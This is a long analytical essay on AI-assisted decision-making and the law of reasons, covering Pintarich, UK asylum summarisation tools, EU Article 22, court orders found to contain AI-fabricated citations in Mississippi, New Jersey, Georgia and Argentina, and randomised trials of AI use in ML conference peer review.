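*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned a man who had filed four years of tax returns late. Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed a payment plan with him, entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a payout figure "inclusive of" interest, which would have reduced his debt by about A$318,000. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office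 later said that it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he hadn't reached any view on the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. They therefore held that no decision on the interest had been made, despite the letter. They conceded that this might look unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters,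 but they thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He thought a court should ask whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it unchecked, and who would not be allowed to disown it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

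The majority's test could help the student if the officer signed the model's draft without forming any view. She could then argue that he hasn't decided her application and must now do so. But the test requires only that an official reach a conclusion, not that the reasons in the letter be his own, so an officer who thought "refuse" after a glance at the form would probably pass. She would also need evidence of what he was thinking. In *Pintarich*, that evidence came from the officer himself, testifying for the agency, which did not want to be bound by its own letter.

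The test could even hurt her if the model had drafted an approval. She might have given up her flat and bought a plane ticket before the department tried to take the permit back, arguing that nobody had thought about it. Kerr's approach would hold the department to what it sent, much as Judge McMahon held the US government to ChatGPT's classifications in the humanities case. I think Kerr's rule is better for letters that nobody checks, because it makes the agency bear the consequences of not checking. His doubt that such cases would stay rare also looks well founded now that a language model can write a different letter for every applicant.

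### The United Kingdom

English common law doesn't oblige officials to give reasons for every decision, but courts demand them where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary owed prisoners serving mandatory life sentences an explanation of the minimum period he had set. Asylum decisions must meet a stricter standard. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned from barristers, cites case law requiring the official's reasoning to show that he properly considered every factor that might help the applicant.

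The minister in whose name a decision is issued seldom does this considering personally. In *Carltona* (1943), a wartime dispute over the requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that no minister could attend personally to everything, and that an official's decision counts as the minister's own. A language model isn't an official, so *Carltona* presumably doesn't cover a refusal that only the model considered. But if an official reads the model's draft and agrees with it, the government can say that the official decided.

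The Home Office, the British interior ministry, already uses AI at an earlier stage of asylum cases. One tool summarises the transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Another uses the ministry's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in 2024 pilots, the summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by an average of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

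Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and withdrew the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 caseworkers who used the remaining summaries answered a survey about them, and 23 percent of those, about six people, weren't fully confident in the summaries. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made them slow to check.

The ministry found that decisions made with and without the tools were of similar quality. But it tested the summary tool after specialists had removed the bad summaries, and it checked only a sample of decisions. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced a decision. Participants in the writing experiments were often just as confident that AI had not influenced them, but they were wrong.

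In *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing that calls for the government to suspend both the search tool and the summary tool, Alsherif and Deen date the full launch of the first to July 2025 and of the second to April 2026. They say that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original documents. But the Home Office told a member of the public who asked for information that the summaries don't replace the requirement to review the full transcript, and that it would therefore not tell applicants about them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim.

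If caseworkers read every transcript in full, the summaries are fairly harmless, and the barristers agree that no legal issue would arise. But the barristers found no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to do so, and a time saving of a third suggests that some read less closely. Part of the saving may have another cause, since interviewees said the summaries refreshed their memory of a case.

The barristers mainly argue that the official has a duty to consider the applicant's evidence, and that having an AI tool process it isn't enough. A caseworker who relied on a summary that left out a threat to the applicant's brother would have failed to consider the threat, and the refusal could be unlawful even if its reasons read well. The barristers also think applicants have a common-law right to know that officials are using AI and to see the summaries, because applicants are best placed to correct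 them. They don't say that caseworkers have handed their decisions to a machine, since on the available information the tools only assist. This is advice to a campaign group, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

The hypothetical officer's model does more than the Home Office's tools, because it also writes the refusal. If the student could prove that the officer never opened her study plan, she would have a better case in Britain than in Canada, even if the refusal letter were persuasive. But applicants who aren't told about the AI have little reason to look for that proof.

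### The European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The Court of Justice also holds national officials to a similar duty when they apply EU law. Under the Court's usual formula, the statement must disclose the authority's reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to understand it and for a court to review it. Judges assess this from the text and its context, and consider separately whether the reasons are right. A clear, specific letter written by an AI model would normally satisfy the duty.

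Good administration also includes a duty to examine each case carefully and impartially, which gives the student a second argument. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The European Commission refused after consulting a group of experts, whose advice it said it always followed. The Court held the refusal invalid, partly because the group lacked the necessary technical knowledge. An authority that always followed a language model's advice might likewise have to show that the model was competent.

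Data-protection law goes further, but only for some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but telling her how different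 data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

This right would help the student. An immigration office that had kept its prompt could run her application through the model several more times with one fact changed, such as her age or her family's income, and tell her how often it still drafted a refusal. No other right in these four systems comes as close to making an agency reveal what influenced the model's output.

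The office will say that the decision wasn't "solely" automated, because the officer read the draft, if only briefly, and signed it. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), makes that defence harder. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person is involved at the end of the process.

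If the model recommended refusal and the officer nearly always accepts its recommendations, the student can argue that he drew strongly on it. If he had already decided and used the model only to write the letter, she has almost no argument, because the automated part came after the decision. The officer in the example falls between the two. *SCHUFA* also concerned a number that one company calculated and another used, whereas a draft letter sets out an argument that the officer can check and rewrite. Courts could reasonably find that this leaves more room for human judgment, although the experiments on editing suggest that people exercise less judgment than they think.

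### Which courts ask about the thinking

A letter that ignored the study plan would probably be struck down in all four systems. The systems differ on whether to uphold a letter that discusses the plan well if no official had read the plan.

Canadian courts judge an official's decision almost entirely by its text, so they would probably uphold the refusal. This is hard to reconcile with *Cojocaru*, in which Canada's Supreme Court asked whether a judge who copied his reasons had thought independently about the issues. Review under Article 296 also focuses mostly on the text, though the European duty of careful examination extends beyond it. The Australian majority asks whether the official thought about the matter, but is satisfied if the official reached some conclusion. British law, as the barristers read it, is the most demanding, because the official must have considered the applicant's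 actual evidence. This resembles the duty in the American *Morgan* cases.

The European right to an explanation differs from all of these because it concerns how the machine reached its result rather than what the official thought. Perversely, an officer who spends two minutes skimming a draft may deprive the student of an explanation she would have received if no human had been involved.

A practical advantage of reviewing the text is that the student already has the letter and can compare it with what she sent. To prove that nobody read her plan, she needs evidence that only the government holds, and governments have been reluctant to keep or share it. Canada's immigration department was deleting Chinook's output every day when Battista ruled in 2024, and the Home Office has refused to release the prompt behind its asylum summaries.

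## Court judgments found to contain AI text

Since mid-2025, lawyers, reporters and appeals judges have found several court rulings that contain AI text or errors that AI probably caused. Judges can strike down an official's refusal letter for the same kind of factual mistake. The best-documented of these rulings comes from Mississippi, where an appeals court took the case away from the judge 15 months later.

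### The Mississippi order

In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) explains that a school loses its state funding until it complies if it breaks the law twice and leaves the first violation uncorrected for 30 days. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On July 20 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, granted them a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

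Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that do not appear in the law. It stated, with no evidence in the record, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also cited declarations (signed statements offered as evidence) from four people nobody could trace.

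The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22. The next day the court removed the order from the docket, the public list of filings and rulings in a case, and put up a corrected version backdated to July 20. The court gave no explanation, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). The state asked the court to put the original back, marked as superseded, and argued that both sides were entitled to "a complete and accurate record" for the appeal it expected (News From The States).

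Wingate refused on August 1. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, his grounds were that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order and that Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court correct "clerical mistakes" and oversights.

Unlike a clerical mistake, such as a wrong date or a miscopied sum, these errors concerned what the plaintiffs had to prove. To win a restraining order, the plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that they would probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The invented quotations misstated the law they were challenging, and the untraceable declarations and unsupported cancellations were evidence of harm.

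The corrected order still cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that Mississippi Today could not find. Christina Frohock, a University of Miami law professor who studies the dangers of AI to the legal system, hesitated to blame AI for the errors. That was reasonable at the time, because nobody outside Wingate's chambers knew how the order had been produced.

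### Senator Grassley's inquiry

On October 6, 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate to ask whether AI had played any part. Wingate (2025) gave his explanation on October 21 in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which passed it on. By then, three months had gone by since the state pointed out the errors, and in that time he had blocked the law indefinitely.

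Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and answer service, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally went through several rounds of review, including a citation check by software, but somebody had docketed this early draft by mistake before it was reviewed. He called the cause "a lapse in human oversight".

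He wrote that he had removed the order because he didn't want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it in future cases. By "clerical", he explained, he had meant that his staff had failed to confirm some information, not that the core legal reasoning or the result was wrong. He also wrote that the docket gave an accurate history, since an entry recorded that the order had been replaced. That is true, but readers would have needed the original order to see what had changed.

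His account explains how an unreviewed draft reached the public, but not why the replacement cited the invented *Cousins* case. The court issued the replacement after the state complained, so it should have been reviewed. Either the chambers' review missed the nonexistent case or the replacement wasn't reviewed either. Wingate didn't mention the case in his letter, or say whether he had read the July 20 order before it went out.

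At the same time, Grassley wrote to Julien Xavier Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey. On June 30, 2025, Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included invented quotations. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the opinion attributed some of the quotations to other courts and some to the defendants. Litigants pointed out the errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion on the same day that Wingate withdrew his.

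The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes Judge Neals's explanation that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure". This broke the rules of the law school and of Neals's chambers, which banned generative AI for legal research and drafting. The AI use was therefore hidden from the judge as well as the parties, and the ban did not reveal it. Neals also said that the opinion was an early draft that should never have reached the docket.

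Two judges in different states gave nearly the same account within days of each other. Both may be accurate, since one would expect invented cases to survive in an unreviewed draft. But the account is also the most comfortable one for a judge to give, because it blames the filing of the document rather than the judge's own reading. Outsiders can't check it, because litigants can't question a judge, just as the brokers in the *Morgan* cases couldn't question the Secretary of Agriculture.

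Grassley's letters therefore obtained what the parties probably could not have obtained themselves. But a system should not depend on a senator taking an interest. Both rulings had already made the news, and the Mississippi one concerned a politically charged law. The Administrative Office's director, Robert Conrad, told Grassley that the office had only anecdotal knowledge of incidents involving AI and the integrity of court filings, and did not track them nationally. The Volokh Conspiracy takes this to mean that nobody counts withdrawn opinions either.

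### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Mississippi appealed the indefinite block (a preliminary injunction) to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On August 21, 2026, the court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether a different judge should take the case, according to News From The States. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

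Judge Wingate maintained that the errors in his restraining order, which included invented parties, quotations and declarations, never affected its reasoning or result. He reached the same result in the corrected order and again in the later injunction, which gives his claim some support. But a judge who has publicly blocked a law is unlikely to change his mind in the three days it takes to fix the text, and by the time of the injunction he had ruled for the plaintiffs twice. The later rulings therefore don't show that he would have reached the same result without the first draft.

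The panel ruled for the state in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* on October 22, 2026. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for himself and Judge Kurt Engelhardt, threw out the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to reassign the case. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and the orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. He noted that the panel was lucky to have the original order, which Wingate had removed from public view. The judges could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

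Appeals courts rarely move a case to a new judge. The Fifth Circuit uses two tests, and the panel found that the case met both. Under the first, the court considers whether the judge would find it hard to set aside views he has already expressed, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste more effort than it is worth. Under the second, it considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The second is close to the test the Canadian judge passed in *Cojocaru*.

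The ruling gives only limited guidance on AI. Smith relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, and he also faulted the trial court for misreading Supreme Court precedents, a mistake that need not involve AI. Only two of the three judges endorsed the criticism. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined just the last paragraph, which contained the orders. The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, though Smith spent about ten pages telling the next judge how to read it and what law to apply.

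The remedy mainly harmed the teachers and students, who lost their protection because the state can enforce the law again. They had not written the order or opposed the state's request to correct it. However, the plaintiffs might have lost the injunction even if every citation had been real, because of the misread precedents. They may ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. The panel did not sanction Wingate, and Robinson contrasts this with the fines and bar referrals that lawyers can face for the same kind of fabrication.

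### Georgia and Argentina

In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife asked to reopen a divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't properly notified her of the lawsuit. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order, possibly using AI.

When the wife appealed and pointed out the invented cases, the husband's lawyer filed a brief with 15 citations, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500. Its ruling came on the same day as Neals's flawed opinion. The judges thought the lawyer's filings showed signs of generative AI but made no finding about how the invented cases got into the trial judge's order. They didn't need to, because the order relied on law that didn't exist and the judge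 who signed it had evidently not looked the cases up.

The judge in *Jefferson v. Upton* signed an order that cited a witness who had never testified, without any AI being involved. AI makes this kind of mistake easier, because a lawyer in a hurry can now produce invented authorities without meaning to, and a judge who signs a party's draft without checking it will adopt them.

The Argentine case differs from those in which an invented case or false quotation revealed the use of AI. In 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment contained a sentence, in Spanish, saying that point IV was now re-edited, without citations and "ready to copy and paste". Evidently a chatbot had written this sentence to the judge, and he had copied it into the judgment along with the text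 it introduced.

In October 2025 the criminal appeals chamber in Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Argentine judges must give reasons for a conviction, and the chamber reasoned that these must be the judge's own and must let the defendant and a higher court follow how the evidence led to the verdict. A stray sentence in the judgment showed that a machine had written some of the text, but nobody could tell how much, or what the judge had asked for. The chamber therefore couldn't rule out that he had handed part of the decision to the chatbot. Doing so would violate the defendant's right to a decision by the judge whom the law assigns to the case, and the AI guidelines of the province's highest court also forbid it.

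The sentence is ambiguous. A model that has "re-edited" a passage was presumably working from an earlier version. The judge may have written that version himself and had AI polish his prose, which many judges consider harmless, or the same chatbot may have generated it minutes earlier.

The chamber resolved this doubt against the judge. Courts elsewhere usually resolve it in the decision-maker's favor, as in *Cojocaru* and the American cases on agencies. The Argentine approach seems right for a criminal conviction, where doubt ordinarily helps the defendant and the state can hold another trial. It would be burdensome as a general rule. If any trace of a chatbot voided a judgment, the parties would face a second trial and witnesses would have to testify again, even if the judge had used the chatbot only to fix punctuation.

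### Whether the fault lies in the AI, the error or the hiding

In New Jersey and Georgia, and in the first weeks of the Mississippi case, the errors alone were enough to explain what the courts did. As with the nonexistent studies in the Hennepin case, it didn't matter who or what had invented the material, and the parties didn't have to prove how the errors arose.

Neals and Wingate could also fix the error simply by withdrawing the flawed text and issuing an accurate version. If the text view were right, a complete correction would have ended the matter in Mississippi on July 23.

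The court then made matters much worse. It replaced the order without explaining why and gave the new version the old date, and Wingate kept the original out of public view and dismissed the errors as clerical. He could have given the parties in July the brief explanation he gave the senator in October. Putting that explanation on the docket with both versions of the order would have given the state everything it asked for. It would also have shown the plaintiffs how weak the first ruling was while they still had time to ask for a better one.

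It is hard to say how much this concealment contributed to the change of judge, because Smith could also rely on the fabrications and the misread precedents. But the first test concerns the appearance of justice, and a judge who hides his own order from the court that will review it damages that appearance more than a clerk's bad draft does. Wingate had a legitimate concern that somebody might cite the flawed order, but he could have addressed it by labeling the order "superseded".

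AI use was the central fault only in Esquel, and even there the chamber objected to not knowing how the judge had used it. If he had kept the conversation and it showed him pasting in four paragraphs of his own and asking for shorter sentences, the chamber would have had little reason to annul the conviction. If it showed him asking whether the defendant was guilty, the case for annulment would have been overwhelming. He kept no record, or at least offered none, so the chamber could not tell whether he had used AI carefully.

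A recent Fifth Circuit ruling points to a fourth possible fault, in which a judge adopts someone else's analysis without doing their own. This can happen without AI or secrecy, and even when the analysis is sound. In *SEC v. Hill* (August 2026), a trial judge rejected a lender's objection to a plan for distributing money. The plan came from a receiver, a person the court appoints to manage assets, and the judge adopted the receiver's analysis in one paragraph. According to 600 Camp, a blog about the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court threw out the order because the judge hadn't independently worked through the facts and the law, and held that this failed to satisfy due process.

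That reasoning would also apply to a judge who signed an AI model's accurate draft without thinking about it. This would be in tension with *Anderson*, though, and the lack of thought would be hard to prove unless the judge had openly relied on someone else's analysis, as the judge in *SEC v. Hill* did.

The remedies differ partly because of what each court thought had gone wrong. Correcting or withdrawing a ruling repairs the text. A new hearing, as in Georgia, makes a judge, possibly the same one, consider the question again. The Fifth Circuit and the Esquel chamber doubted that the first judge's thinking could be trusted, and both replaced the judge. Of these remedies, only replacing the judge addresses anchoring, since a judge who corrects his own ruling starts from the result he has already announced. Replacement does not prevent the new judge from using AI, and neither court is known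 to have asked for such a safeguard.

### Judgments that leave nothing to find

All of these cases came to light by luck or through somebody's carelessness. In Mississippi the other side was a state government with a legal staff and good reason to read closely. In New Jersey and Georgia a litigant looked up what the judge had cited. In Esquel the judge left the chatbot's sentence in the judgment because he didn't notice it. If he had deleted that line, the rest of the judgment would have been identical, but the chamber would have had no reason to ask who wrote point IV, and the man would still have a conviction.

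The known cases are a sample of only those failures that leave visible marks, so they can't show how often judges use AI to write rulings or whether those rulings are worse than others. They also can't show that AI changed who won. Wingate ruled for the same side in every version, and the chatbot in Esquel may have changed only the wording.

The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every adverse ruling for invented citations, because checking costs less than an appeal. Orders from Wingate's chambers may no longer contain any. He now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently and has staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Those steps would probably have caught *Cousins*. But the measures he listed don't include keeping a clerk's prompts or telling the parties that a model wrote the first draft. If the same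 clerk used Perplexity in the same way today, the order would probably have real plaintiffs and real quotations, and nothing in it would show that a model had drafted it.

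## AI-written reviews in scientific peer review

Rejected authors can seldom appeal the way litigants can. But there is better evidence about AI in peer review than in courts, because some computer-science conferences publish their reviews and have let researchers run randomised trials on them.

### How a report becomes a decision

Large computer-science conferences choose papers much as journal editors do, except that reviewers also give scores. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at ICLR. Software assigns each paper to three or more reviewers, who each write a report and give a score. The authors reply, and reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who acts as editor, weighs the reports and writes a "meta-review" that recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. More senior chairs compare the recommendations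 and make the final decision.

Small differences in scores matter because many papers sit near the cutoff. For ICLR 2027, most papers had three reviews on a four-level scale by early November 2026. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated a conference with those features that accepted the top 32 percent of papers by average score. About 17 percent of papers were above the cutoff and another 21 percent were exactly on it, for example with two 2s and a 3. A paper on the cutoff would have been accepted if one reviewer had scored it a point higher and rejected if one reviewer had scored it a point lower.

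A reviewer can upload a paper to a chatbot, paste the answer into the review form and pick a score to match, all without disclosing it. The authors and area chair then see what looks like an expert's opinion. The area chair's reasons may also come partly from a model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had worked on ICML 2026. Of 160 area chairs, 75 had used a language model for their duties, and nearly half of those who described their use had it synthesise the reviewers' views. ICML had given area chairs no specific guidance on this.

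A model may also judge a set of reviews poorly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI "meta-reviewer" with expert scientists who assessed the same criticisms of papers from *Nature* family journals. The AI judged many criticisms in one conversation, and its first verdict on a paper carried over to its later verdicts. When several reviewers raised similar concerns about one paper, the AI rated every concern significant for nearly the same reasons, while the experts rated them marginal.

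Authors can reply to reviews, and replies seem to help. Arbuzov and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30 percent of the scores on papers that reached a decision and lowered 1.5 percent. When a paper had one review far below the rest, ICLR accepted it 53 percent of the time if that reviewer raised the score and 19 percent if the reviewer didn't, though some reviewers may have raised their scores because they could see which way the decision was going.

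Authors write their replies for a person who has read the paper. In Kim's survey, 15 percent of the reviewers whom ICML allowed limited AI help had used a model to understand, evaluate or answer authors' replies. Replies also work best against factual mistakes. Authors can cite the page that contains a supposedly missing experiment, but they have no page to cite against the judgment that their contribution is minor, and they can't ask whether the reviewer or a chatbot made that judgment.

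Before decisions were made, authors withdrew a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025, including more than half of the lowest-scoring tenth. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a promising paper that its authors withdrew from ICLR 2026 after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's detector classed as entirely AI-generated. The detector can't show that the criticisms were wrong, but after the withdrawal nobody at the conference had to check them.

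Even authors who did not withdraw their papers had less protection than usual that year. Partway through the discussion, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and published reviewers' names, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR (2026) froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, and asked new area chairs to infer how the discussion would have ended.

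### Whether AI changes which papers get in

The first good evidence came from ICLR 2024, whose reviewers had access to the chatbots of late 2023. Russo Latona and colleagues ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews, subtracted its false-positive rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, and estimated that at least 15.8 percent were written with AI assistance. Among reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted ones gave scores averaging 0.14 points higher on the 10-point scale.

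To test whether AI-assisted reviews affected decisions, the study matched papers on similar topics with similar scores. Suppose two such papers each have human scores of 6 and 5, and the third review is AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. If, across many such matches, the papers with the AI-assisted review are accepted more often, that review is a plausible reason. Across 5,132 papers matched in this way, those with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The gap was 4.9 points for papers whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted about 74 percent of papers in that range when all their reviews were human.

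But as in Emi's comparison of scores, nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use AI, so part of the gap may come from hurried reviewers who would have given generous scores anyway.

ICLR 2025 tested a milder use of AI. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that read finished reviews and suggested how to make them clearer. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the submission already answered, and rude remarks. It didn't see the scores or propose new criticisms, and only the reviewer and the organisers saw its suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive this feedback.

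Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two AI researchers, not knowing which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The average change in scores was no different from the control group's. ICLR accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8 percent of papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

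*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey and interviews with reviewers who had received the feedback. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to judge the paper, and some doubted that the tool could offer much of substance. When one reviewer wrote that a paper might not suit ICLR, the system asked for specific reasons, which was a fair request because an author would want to know them. But the reviewer had already reached a view and could ignore the question, so the trial provides little evidence about reviewers who read an AI's verdict first.

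The ICML 2026 trial came closer to ordinary reviewing. Kim and colleagues compared a ban on language models with a looser rule that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser rule. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rule, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7 percent longer.

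The trial could have missed an effect of AI on verdicts because it compared rules, and many reviewers ignored theirs. In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned individual reviewers to a rule and looked at 940 papers with reviews from both groups. Pangram classed 48 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written and 35 percent of those under the looser rule, so the rule changed the text of about one review in eight. The difference in scores was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points. If the rule affected scores only through those reviews, AI could have shifted each of their scores by up to about half a point (0.07 ÷ 0.13) without the trial detecting it.

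Pangram may miss reviewers who used AI only to understand the paper. If so, the rule changed more behaviour than Pangram detected, and the largest possible effect on scores is smaller. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the looser rule reported using a model, compared with 22.5 percent under the ban. If the gap was that large among randomly assigned reviewers, the effect could be at most about a tenth of a point, so limited help probably has little effect on scores. The trial wasn't designed to test what happens when reviewers hand over the whole judgment, which both rules forbade.

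Randomly choosing which reviewers see an AI report before scoring a paper would settle whether the report influences their scores. No results from such an experiment appear to exist yet. NeurIPS 2026 has been running the closest experiment, in which volunteers review without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with a structured AI tool.

### Whether the reports become more alike

Several reports from the same model are worth less than the same number of independent reports because they can share the same errors. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how similar such reports are. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and compared the content of the reviews numerically. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI reviews of the same paper scored 0.88, and the conference's own reviews scored 0.81.

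The AI-written reviews were also repetitive across papers. Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers contained the phrase "how does the method handle", while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent of papers. The effect was much smaller among reviews that people submitted to ICLR. Those that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The effect may have been smaller because reviewers used different models and prompts, or edited the results.

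Agreement among AI reviewers isn't a fault if they agree on the truth, and their scores are more useful than their wording for judging whether they do. In Baumann's experiment, the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. But human reviewers barely agree with each other either. Arbuzov and colleagues put the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper at about 0.2. An AI reviewer might therefore match a human nearly as well as another human would, but a second AI review adds less than a second human one because it repeats more of the first.

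Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score is higher for the accepted paper about 82 percent of the time, and the average AI score 71 percent. But area chairs made those decisions after reading the reviews, and may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

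### Bans, permissions and punishments

Funders and publishers were early to set rules on AI in peer review. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them, mainly to keep the applications confidential. Conferences have since adopted widely different rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025 banned reviewers from using language models to write or translate any part of a review, even if the model ran on the reviewer's own computer. Kim and colleagues found that *Nature* allows reviewers to use AI for help with language if they keep the manuscript out of public tools, whereas conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery allow it only if reviewers share none of the paper.

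Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, reports that ISCA 2026 banned AI reviewing, while ASPLOS 2026, another leading computer architecture conference, allowed it with disclosure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is letting reviewers use AI for its 2027 meeting.

ICML tried to satisfy everyone with two rules for reviewers, one banning LLM use and one looser. Its *LLM Policy* lists among its aims respect for authors who don't want their papers "fed to LLMs". Authors insisted on the ban for 29 percent of papers. Reviewers chose the ban, the looser rule or either, and the organisers assigned nobody who preferred the looser rule to the ban.

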